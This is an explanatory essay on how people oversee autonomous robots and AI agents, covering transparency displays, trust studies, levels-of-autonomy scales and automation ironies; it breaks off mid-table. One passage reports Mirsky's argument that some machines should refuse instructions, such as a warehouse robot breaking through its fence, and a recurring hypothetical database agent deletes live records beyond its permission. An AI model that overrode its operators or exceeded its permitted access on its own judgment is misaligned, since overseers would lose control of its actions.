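Bhaskara reviewed these experiments and concluded that showing an agent's reasons can improve decisions, but that adding predictions or uncertainty does not reliably improve them further. Chen, Barnes and colleagues write instead that operators' performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. The conclusions differ partly because Chen, Barnes and colleagues' summary covers the vehicle-planning and squad-robot projects but not the convoy. Bhaskara's conclusion fits the full set of experiments better, especially since Barnes and colleagues, a group with two of the same researchers as that summary, call the benefit of showing uncertainty unclear.

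Chen and colleagues had expected more information to increase operators' workload. In three studies that used a standard workload questionnaire, however, people reported no significant difference between displays. Decisions also took about as long with each display in the vehicle-planning and convoy studies, although in one of the soldier-route experiments people spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more to read. These results are encouraging, but a display can also add no work because nobody reads it. The convoy experiments recorded participants' eye movements partly because questionnaires can miss differences in mental effort.

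Trust followed no clear pattern. It rose when the robot showed its uncertainty in Mercado's study and when it showed its predictions in the squad-robot study. In the convoy study, trust differed little among the three groups, but it was lowest in the group that got reasons without the age of the report. That group also accepted the fewest wrong recommendations. Since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, slightly lower trust was probably the correct response. A manufacturer that judged this display by how much people trusted the robot would have considered it a failure.

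### Checking the advice or going along with it

People can follow a robot even after watching it fail, as Paul Robinette and colleagues showed in 2016 with a staged fire. A robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and for some of them it wandered into another room on the way. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit the participants had not used before, and all 26 followed it rather than leaving the way they had come in. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

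The robot gave no reasons, so this study did not test whether reasons would have helped. Participants may also have assumed that a university would not lead them into a real fire. But those whose robot had wandered into the wrong room minutes earlier had direct evidence that it was unreliable and, under stress, did not act on it. A line on a screen about the robot's error rate would probably have had even less effect.

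Explanations can also make people more willing to accept bad advice. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people who used an AI model to judge reviews or answer law-school admission questions accepted its advice more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was correct. In Mercado's study, by contrast, people became better at telling good plans from bad ones. Mercado's participants could compare the software's reasons with separate messages, while an explanation of a review mostly refers to text the person has already read.

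The effort needed to check an AI's answer also seems to matter. In experiments with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when they made checking its answer much easier than solving the maze alone. People have little reason to read an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task.

An online study in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) makes it possible to estimate the value of checking a robot's advice. Its 221 participants, 196 of whom were included in the analysis, searched simulated buildings, half of which held gunmen. A robot went in first and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. A search in heavy armour took 7 seconds. In light armour, it took 3 seconds if the building was empty and 23 if there were gunmen, including time to recover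 from an injury.

The study used its own three levels of transparency. The simplest display showed the robot's finding and recommendation. The next added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors had detected, and the fullest added seven thermal images from inside the building, which people could examine themselves.

Somebody who always followed the robot would be right to wear light armour in 35% of buildings, wrong to do so in 15%, and in heavy armour in the other 50%. Their average time per building would be

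0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 23 + 0.5 × 7 = 8 seconds

Ignoring the robot and always wearing heavy armour would take 7 seconds, so obeying it is worse than having no robot. But if the images let a person work out the truth every time, the average would fall to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7, or 5 seconds. The images can therefore save up to 2 seconds per building compared with ignoring the robot, and a person who needs longer than that to study them gains nothing. Participants were not told how often the robot was wrong, so they could not have made this calculation.

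Akash and colleagues used the participants' choices to build a statistical model of their trust and workload. The model estimated an 87% probability that a person started with high trust. In most situations, the fullest display was the most likely to move somebody from high trust to low trust, which the researchers attribute to people spotting the robot's mistakes. But they inferred trust from whether people followed the advice, so the study is better evidence of what people did than of how they felt. A person who saw a gunman in an image and overruled the robot would count as distrustful even if she had simply checked its advice.

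Barnes and colleagues also describe preliminary results from Wang and colleagues in which people who understood the basis of a simulated robot's decisions followed its wrong advice less often. Reasons seem to encourage checking when the operator has something independent to check them against and the time to do it. The search robot's operator can check them against her video while the radio link works. If the video has frozen, a well-written reason may do little except reassure her.

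### How much to explain

Designers have to balance how much an explanation conveys against the effort of taking it in. Some experiments have found that explanations add to workload, others that they reduce it by saving people from looking for information elsewhere, and others that they make little difference. Akash's model suggests that adding information to a display can either reduce workload or increase it. People who were already working hard were less likely to remain so with the middle display than with the simplest one, perhaps because the simplest one gave them too little information and left them confused. They were most likely to remain so with the fullest display.

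Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat this balance mathematically. They consider a robot that gives each situation a score, called a reward, and acts to get high scores. An explanation groups situations together so that a person has less to learn. The best grouping is the one with the highest value of

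(information about the score) − β × (detail about the situation)

Both quantities are measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. β is the weight of the penalty on detail, so a designer would raise it for a busier operator.

For example, suppose there are eight equally likely kinds of room, and the robot gives each of four scores to two kinds. Let β be 0.2.

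| Explanation | Information about the score | Detail | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all eight kinds of room | 2 bits | 3 bits | 1.4 |
| Sorts them into four groups by score | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.6 |
| Sorts them into "good" and "bad" halves | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.8 |

Four groups are best here, because listing all eight kinds adds detail but no more information about the score. In experiments on two tasks, Sanneman and colleagues found that people reported higher workload with more detailed explanations, and had a poorer understanding of what the robot valued when explanations lost more information about the score. On the task that needed more complicated pictures, a second measure of understanding was not linked to this information loss, so the way a display presents the groups also matters.

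Because this method groups situations by how the robot scores them, an overseer may not learn what the robot overlooks. If the robot gives the same score to a room with a cracked ceiling and a room with a sound one, the explanation will put them together. The explanation will be accurate, but it won't show the operator that the robot ignores cracks, which she needs to know.

Supervising several machines makes the balance harder to strike. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 26 students recordings of drone searches in which several drones explained their actions at once. For example, a drone might report that it was flying lower and slower because of mist. By the researchers' count, 83% of the students could not understand or verify all the simultaneous events.

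Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then changed the display so that a drone gave a full explanation only when its confidence in its decision fell below a set level. Otherwise a coloured border showed that it was acting on its own. They also put the relevant video frames beside the explanation, so that people could check it without searching the screen. Adding the frames seems clearly useful. Limiting the explanations saves attention but depends on the drone's confidence being low when it might be wrong. One of their recordings showed a drone that had mistaken a ball for a person and started tracking it. If a drone makes such a mistake with high confidence, the operator gets no explanation.

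The display can also adapt to the operator. Akash and colleagues designed a controller that estimates the operator's trust and workload from recent decisions and adjusts the level of transparency to match. They report that this can improve the joint performance of person and machine.

Operators can also study a robot's behaviour after the mission, when they have more time. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 66 people supervised two simulated ground vehicles. The vehicles drove themselves but sometimes needed help or marked the wrong object. Between two runs, some participants reviewed a replay with coloured outlines showing hazards and what each vehicle was doing on its own. Others watched an ordinary screen recording or listened to a spoken review.

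Performance improved in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Since every group had a review, practice may explain some of the improvement. The replay helped situation awareness more, particularly among people who started with little. This is promising for training, but it also shows that people can understand more about a robot without making better decisions, at least over two runs.

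### What a few hours in a simulator can miss

Most of these participants were students or online workers who were new to the system. The convoy study had to drop 16 of its first 76 recruits, including three who fell asleep during their sessions. A professional operator might be more likely to stay awake, but would also develop habits over months that a single session can't reproduce. She might learn which explanations matter, or stop reading them.

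The machines in these experiments also failed far more often than most organisations would tolerate. The recommendation was wrong in 37% of Mercado's scenarios, and so were 34% of RoboLeader's recommendations and 30% of the armour recommendations. Researchers need frequent errors to get enough data, but frequent errors also give participants a good reason to keep checking. If Mercado's software had been wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a participant making 24 decisions would have had about a 2% chance of seeing an error. A study of how people handle such rare errors would need thousands of decisions, and its participants would read hundreds of correct explanations for every wrong one.

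## Scales of autonomy and what they measure

A good display helps only with decisions that the operator still takes part in. Levels of autonomy are named steps on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide decisions. Many such scales exist, and they measure different things, so the same machine can be near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles contains a ten-level scale. The table paraphrases a later version by Sheridan, which Andrew Williams reproduces in his chapter of Williams and Scharre's book.

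| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
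| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

From level 1 to level 7, the person has less and less say in the decision. From level 7 to level 9, the computer acts alone, and the levels differ only in what the person hears afterwards. Suppose two copies of the database agent have the same permissions, but one emails the staff after every job and the other only keeps a log. The first is at level 7 and the second at level 8, although they can do the same damage.

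The numbers only rank the levels. Williams points out that level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3, and that nobody can compare the sizes of the steps from 1 to 2 and from 7 to 8. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

Other scales look similar but measure something else. In 2004 a NATO industry group sorted drones into four levels by where their behaviour comes from: an operator's commands, a fixed program, rules for reaching a goal, or rules that the machine can revise for itself. It placed nearly all the drones of the time in the first two levels. Clough's scale, also for military drones, mainly measures what the aircraft can cope with. A drone at level 1 flies a pre-planned mission, one at level 4 adapts to faults, and one at level 6 cooperates with other aircraft as events unfold. Better software could move a drone up several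 levels while its operator kept the same right to approve or veto its actions.

### Four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can have a different level of automation for each. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, since automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

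The search robot might gather information almost entirely by itself. It analyses the pictures and marks shapes that could be survivors for the operator to check. It suggests a stairwell but leaves the choice to her, then climbs the stairs without help. Its automation is therefore high for gathering, moderate for analysis, low for choosing and high for action.

A database agent that sees only the records an engineer pastes into it, and chooses and runs its own commands, might have the same average level of automation as the robot. But it is more worrying because its automation is highest where mistakes turn into actions.

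The extra detail makes the scheme harder to use. Ten levels for each of four functions allow 10,000 profiles. Proud and colleagues later wrote a scale for NASA's Johnson Space Center with eight levels for each of four similar functions, which still allows 4,096. Williams notes that the result also depends on where people draw the line between functions. For example, when the database agent ranks pairs of records by how likely they are to be duplicates, one engineer might call this analysis and another choosing.

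### Who watches the road

The levels for cars are probably the best known. They come from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, and depend mostly on who has to watch the road and where the system can drive.

| Level | What the car does | Who must watch the road | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or helps briefly, for example with emergency braking | Driver | Not applicable |
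| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Driver | In set conditions |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Driver | In set conditions |
| 3 | Drives, and asks the driver to take over when necessary | Car | In set conditions |
| 4 | Drives, and reaches a safe stop by itself when necessary | Car | In set conditions |
| 5 | Drives, and reaches a safe stop by itself when necessary | Car | Wherever a person could drive |

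The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most to drivers, because at level 3 they may look away while the system is driving. The step from level 4 to level 5 doesn't change their role. A driverless taxi that works only in one city is at level 4, however well it drives there.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts these levels to artificial agents in general. At level 1, a grammar checker suggests corrections. At level 2, a robot vacuum cleaner needs help after a pause. At level 3, a surgical robot stitches a wound by itself but calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At level 4, a warehouse robot runs a fenced site, and supervisors can override it.

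Mirsky also thinks some machines should be able to refuse an instruction, as a guide dog refuses to step in front of a car even if its handler tells it to. At level 4, the warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. Disobeying a person is a different kind of independence from acting without approval. Sheridan and Verplank's scale includes it only at the top, where the computer ignores the person altogether.

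### Difficulty of the mission and surroundings

A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology designed a framework called ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems). It scores a machine on three axes: how independent it is of people, how complex its mission is, and how difficult its environment is. A robot lawnmower and a robot exploring a cave might both work for an hour without help, but the cave robot would score much higher on mission and environment.

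As Williams describes the method, assessors break the mission into smaller tasks, give each task a score and a weight on each axis, and combine the results into a score for the whole mission. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the search robot's independence, out of 10, is 9 for mapping, 6 for choosing a route and 0 for moving rubble. With equal weights, its average is

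(9 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 5

If the assessors give moving rubble four times the weight of each other task, because it is so dangerous, the average becomes

(9 + 6 + 4 × 0) / 6 = 2.5

The robot hasn't changed, and neither number describes any of its three tasks.

Counting the environment makes sense for comparing what robots can achieve, since crossing a car park alone is much easier than crossing a collapsed building. But a robot can then get a higher overall score by working in a harder environment, even if people make the same decisions as before. Someone who wants to know how much control people have should look at the independence axis separately.

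### The user's role

A car driver's job is fairly fixed, but the user of an AI agent can work with it in many ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement, and names its five levels after what the user does.

| Level | User's role | How they work together |
|---|---|---|
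| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request or makes suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, but needs approval for consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user watches and can stop it in an emergency |

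Feng and colleagues illustrate this with one agent, which a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent then reads the reports while the user analyses the data. At level 3, the agent does most of the work and checks its sources with the user, who can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over or edit its text directly.

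The agent's model and tools stay the same throughout. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can consult its user before every action, and a much less capable one can work alone on a simple task.

People who know Sheridan and Verplank's scale could easily misread this one. On their scale, a computer that needs approval is at level 5 of 10. On this scale, the approver role is at level 4 of 5, because the agent requests approval only for consequential actions and does everything else by itself. An engineer who approves every command is closer to the operator role.

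The "user" can also be another AI agent. Feng and colleagues describe a person who puts a medical question to a chatbot, which then consults a specialised medical agent and so becomes that agent's user. If the chatbot directed the medical agent step by step, the medical agent would be at level 1 even if no person supervised the exchange. A low level on this scale is therefore evidence of human control only if the user is human.

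### Capability, permission and reach

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability but provide no scale for capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, proposes one scale for what an agent can do and another for what an organisation allows it to do.

Their capability levels run from C1, a model that recognises patterns when somebody calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. The permission levels, A1 to A5, have informal names:

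- **A1, "hands on":** a person starts every task, and the agent does only that task.
- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to undo it or some other safeguard.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual steps.
- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions.

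Organisations already separate ability from permission when managing staff. An employee may be able to negotiate a contract but still need a manager's signature. Zheng and colleagues applied the same idea to a data-engineering agent used at a company. They rated the agent as highly capable but deliberately held it to a lower level of permission.

This distinction would also help after an accident. If the database agent deleted live records, the company could establish whether the agent had exceeded its permission or a manager had given it too much, which would be harder to establish from a single autonomy level.

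The weakness is that a system's capability limits how much permission it can have. A C1 system can have at most A1, at which a person starts every task. But a simple script that copies a database every night has little capability in this sense, and it can safely run for years without anybody starting it. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which seems right but is hard to reconcile with this rule.

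*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps Feng's five roles and adds a separate scale for an agent's reach, which it calls agency. At level 1, the agent can work only with the text it receives. At level 2 it has safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources. At level 4 it can make changes to outside systems that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as making a payment.

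Whether people can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A deletion with no backup is permanent even if an engineer approved it.

Two agents with the same autonomy can pose very different risks. Safin and Balta describe one agent that continuously scans new laws and posts summaries on an internal page, and another that completes procurement filings and writes to official records at every step. People only observe in both cases, but a mistake by the first agent produces a bad summary, while a mistake by the second may take a formal appeal to reverse. Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy should usually have less reach, since people have fewer chances to correct it. The reasoning is sensible, although the curves they draw to illustrate the trade-off are not based on measurements.

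Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of an agent. The other four are how the agent interacts with its environment, how it learns, how it pursues goals and how consistent it stays over time.

### One agent, one rover and one car

The scales are easiest to compare when applied to particular machines. Suppose the company has switched off approvals for its database agent. The agent keeps a log and the staff can stop it, but nobody watches it continuously.

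The second machine is a Mars rover. Engineers on Earth choose its destination and send it a plan for the day, and it finds its own way around rocks. Radio signals take roughly 3 to 22 minutes each way, so nobody on Earth can steer it in real time. The third machine is a car that steers and controls its speed on a motorway while the driver watches the road.

The classifications below are judgements based on the published definitions. The driving levels apply only by analogy to the agent and the rover, and the user roles and the levels of permission and reach apply only by analogy to the two vehicles.

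| Scale | Database agent | Mars rover | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | 8 | 7 for its path, 4 or lower for its destination | 7 |
| Four functions | High for all four | High for all four on its path, low for choosing its destination | High for all four, with the driver checking |
| Driving levels (0–5) | 4, because nobody has to watch or stand ready | 4, because nobody can watch as it drives | 2, because the driver must watch |
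| ALFUS | High independence, moderate mission, easy environment | Moderate independence, difficult mission, very difficult environment | Low independence, easy mission, moderate environment |
| User's role (1–5) | 5, observer | 1 or 2 during planning, 5 during the drive | 5 or 2 |
| Permission (A1–A5) | A4 | A4 during the drive | A3 |
| Reach (1–5) | 5, if it can delete records permanently | 5, because it could get stuck for good | 5, because nobody can undo a crash |

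The car's ratings are the most contradictory. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale it is at level 7 of 10, only one level below the database agent, because it turns the wheel without asking. On the driving scale it is at level 2 of 5, because a person has to supervise it all the time. Both ratings are correct, but a buyer who heard only the first might reasonably conclude that she could read a book while the car drove, which would be dangerous.

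The driver's role is ambiguous because Feng and colleagues' levels combine several things. She watches, like an observer, but can take the wheel at any moment, like a collaborator.

The rover's level of autonomy depends on the time of day. During planning, people make almost all the important decisions. During the drive they make none, and even "observer" overstates their role. They may not be able to stop the rover, because a picture and the command sent in response take at least six minutes in total.

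The database agent scores low on ALFUS's environment axis because a database is much more orderly than the surface of Mars. The low score should give the company little reassurance, because the agent may need people least of the three machines from hour to hour, and it can permanently delete thousands of records in much less time than a rover takes to reach the next rock.

### The case against levels

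The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, wanted to abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), reviewed many studies of these levels funded by the Defense Department and found them of little help to designers, and even counterproductive.

The task force objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that engineers can design a vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a system can be at several levels at once, because some functions may need a person in the loop while others run without one.

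For example, the label "level 5: acts with approval" would fit the search robot while it waits for permission to lift a slab, but not the mapping it does alone in the meantime or anything it does after its radio link fails.

Williams, like Scharre, thinks autonomy has a definite meaning only in relation to a task. He prefers the term "system with autonomous functions".

The task force thought that the armed forces underused proven functions such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a lost link. But it objected to people treating the levels as a roadmap for development, because this led to machines with particular functions instead of ones that could cope with surprises.

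The Defense Science Board proposed that designers decide explicitly which mental tasks belong to the person and which to the computer. This division could differ between phases of a mission, and between the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander. Designers would also have to state their trade-offs. For example, software that gives more precise results in well-understood situations may be more brittle in others.

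In a 2013 article on myths about autonomous systems, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued that "autonomy" has at least two meanings: the ability to manage without help, and the freedom to act without outside control. A single scale merges the two. They also argued that a machine's independence varies with the task and the situation, so ranking whole machines by it makes little sense.

The split between capability and permission largely meets the first of these objections but not the second, since a company could still label a whole application A3. These criticisms are convincing against using one number for a machine, but weaker against using a level for one function in stated conditions. Designers who follow the task force's advice still have to record how much the computer does in each phase, and a short list of levels is a convenient way to do that.

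### Why regulators and buyers still use them

Levels of autonomy began partly as a way for defence leaders to check whether their programmes were delivering the autonomy they had planned. Williams thinks simple scales still give policymakers a reasonable grasp of the subject and are easy to write into laws and guidance, although they are too ambiguous for engineering.

Zheng and colleagues limit themselves to five levels for a similar reason. The people who review AI projects in a large company include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers, and they may apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. The levels also have to last for years while the technology changes quickly, so Zheng and colleagues base them on visible behaviour and on who has the authority to decide, rather than on particular models or test scores.

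Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating how autonomously an agent behaves, so that other developers know what to expect before they connect their own systems to it. Certificates based on five classes would be practical, but developers would be unlikely to read ones that used 10,000 profiles.

How much useful information a simple class leaves out depends on what people need it for. A car buyer mainly needs to know whether she may stop watching the road, and she can learn that from the driving levels. The levels don't measure how well the car brakes, but she can find that out separately. Noel Sharkey's levels for weapons are similarly narrow, covering only how a person takes part in choosing targets.

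A company buying a database agent needs to know at least whether a person approves its actions and whether anybody can undo them. It would learn much more from the label "observer, with changes that are hard to undo" than from "level 5". The label also has to specify which functions it covers and when it applies. For example, an agent certified at the approver level is no longer at that level if the company switches approvals off at night.

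## Whether more autonomy leaves people with less control

A company that lets its database agent act without human approval at night seems to give up control in exchange for autonomy. Its engineer no longer decides which deletions go ahead, or anything else she hands over to the agent. The first seven levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale are defined so that people lose control as the machine gains autonomy.

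Many researchers make the stronger claim that delegation also weakens people's control over the decisions they keep. Once the engineer no longer reads the agent's commands, she still has a stop button, but she may be worse at telling when to press it.

### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic case for the stronger claim. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial plants where a computer handles normal operation and a person handles the rest. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks. These are mostly watching the computer and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

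Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-judged adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After long enough watching a computer run the plant, an experienced operator may control it no better than a novice, and he will take over only when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

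An operator needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the plant was doing. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once must decide with very little information.

Watching an automated system is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings is of limited help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A computer can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the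 results look acceptable, and an engineer watching the database agent's log scroll past is in roughly the same position.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is cheap and simple. For failures that would be over within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators could gain time with responses they had practised on a simulator, or keep up their skills by running the plant by hand for part of each shift. She did not conclude that engineers should automate less, but the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

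Her paper argues from examples and doesn't report an experiment. One of her concerns has probably become more serious since 1983. The operators of early automated plants had once run them by hand, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills. Some engineers who now supervise database agents may never have repaired a damaged database themselves.

### Eighteen experiments

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested the stronger claim in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked a system as more automated if it did more of one function, such as analysing information, or also took on a later one, such as choosing an action. They expected more automation to help while it worked and do more harm when it failed, a pattern called the "lumberjack effect" after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

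Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rankings. For each experiment, they calculated a correlation that is +1 if more automation always went with a higher score, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no pattern.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
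| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, but the other three support the effect.

The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also recommended or chose an action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers' explanation is that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks.

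The results of a flight simulation fit the same explanation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them to release the weapon than they did under full automation.

Onnasch and colleagues did not find a moderate level of automation that avoided the trade-off. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when it is very important that someone can take over.

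Most of their evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. In a later exchange, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues conceded in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback.

### Nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms and did not find it. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies.

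In a 2009 study, the automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when it failed. The researchers searched the performance data, recordings and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected decline had not occurred.

Another study had sorted six scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting by counting the automatic devices and timing how long they were active, but they could get almost any classification by changing the calculation. It is hard to test what more automation does if experts cannot say which of two realistic jobs is more automated.

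The other two studies varied how much of a written procedure the software carried out for the operator. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. However, the participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the software. The second, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), used licensed crews. It reported that the crews' awareness rose with automation, and that neither workload nor performance after a failure changed in the expected way.

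Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment with licensed crews involved the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself breaks down or gives bad advice, and software that helps people manage faults might well help them with a stuck valve.

They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. Operators also reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted these reports because the trouble did not show in performance.

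These objections considerably weaken the experiment, but they do not vindicate the laboratory results. Jamieson and Skraaning also collected six studies with more realistic settings, two of their own and four from the meta-analysis. None of the five that measured awareness found that it fell. In a reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot scale up results from simple tasks. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that operators in a complex control environment reported less workload as automation increased, even when operations were disrupted. They also found that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

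The failures in the laboratory experiments are more relevant to the engineer with the database agent, because she has to catch the agent's own mistakes, although the control-room crews resemble her more than students do. She could reasonably expect to lose some awareness as she delegates more, but nobody has good evidence of how much a professional loses.

### How many robots one person can supervise

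Even an alert and skilled supervisor has limited time, and more autonomy tempts organisations to spread that time over more machines. In the early 2000s Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and their colleagues at Brigham Young University developed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out:

number of robots = (time a robot works well unattended / time each intervention takes) + 1

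Suppose a search robot works well for 8 minutes before it needs 2 minutes of help. While it works, the operator can help four others for 2 minutes each and get back to the first just as it needs her again. The formula gives 8/2 + 1 = 5 robots.

If better software lets each robot work for 16 minutes without help, the number of robots one person can supervise rises to 9. But Bainbridge warned that automation takes away the easy parts of the job. If the remaining interventions are the hard ones and take 8 minutes each, the number falls to 16/8 + 1 = 3. Making robots more autonomous can therefore increase the number of supervisors they need.

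The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If an aftershock stopped all five at once, the last one would wait 8 minutes while the operator dealt with the others. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the bottom of the fraction. With an average wait of 2 minutes, the operator can handle 8/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3 robots.

The formula also leaves out mistakes that a robot does not report. The operator learns that a robot is stuck because it stops, but a robot that misidentifies a doorway without detecting the error keeps going. With five robots she is busy every minute, so she has no time to look for such errors. The 2 minutes must also include the time she needs to remember where each robot is and what it was doing, so a designer who measures only the correction would underestimate the total.

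A simulator trial of delivery drones, reported in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), seems at first to contradict the formula. Six pilots from the drone company Wing each supervised about 30 drones for an hour, and later an average of 76 for another hour. They had to watch for crewed aircraft entering the area and for a change in the weather. Body-worn sensors showed no significant difference in overall workload between the two sessions.

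At 2 minutes per intervention, one person could supervise 76 drones only if each drone worked unattended for 150 minutes. The pilots managed because the drones flew their own deliveries and dealt with many unexpected events themselves. The pilots watched the airspace and could pause the whole operation, rather than really supervising drones one by one. Their work depended more on what was happening around the fleet than on its size.

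Adams and colleagues had tried to predict the workload with a model in which it grows with the logarithm of the number of drones:

workload = *a* × (1 + 0.5 × ln *n*)

Here *a* is the workload from one drone and *n* is the number of drones. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the predicted workload by about 17%, whereas a model that added the same amount for every drone would multiply it by 2.5. The formula still overestimated the pilots' workload. It predicted averages of about 78 and 92 on a scale where 60 or more counts as overload, but the sensor measurements were generally in the normal range, between 20 and 59.

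The researchers go too far when they say their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. With only six pilots, the study could easily have missed a real difference. All six also took the busier session second, after practising on the easier one.

The pilots were often slow to notice the change in the weather, and a few still had not paused the operation when the experimenters questioned them minutes later. Although their workloads were normal and their overall awareness was good, some of them missed one of the few events that required them to act, as Bainbridge's work on automation would lead us to expect.

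### Control and automation as separate dimensions

A Wing pilot has less control over each drone's path than someone flying it by joystick, but much more control over a delivery service than anyone could have by flying 76 drones by hand. Examples like this led the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman to argue in 2020 that human control and computer automation are separate dimensions, and that designers can often provide a lot of both. He thought one-dimensional scales had misled people into expecting more automation to mean less human control.

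| | Low automation | High automation |
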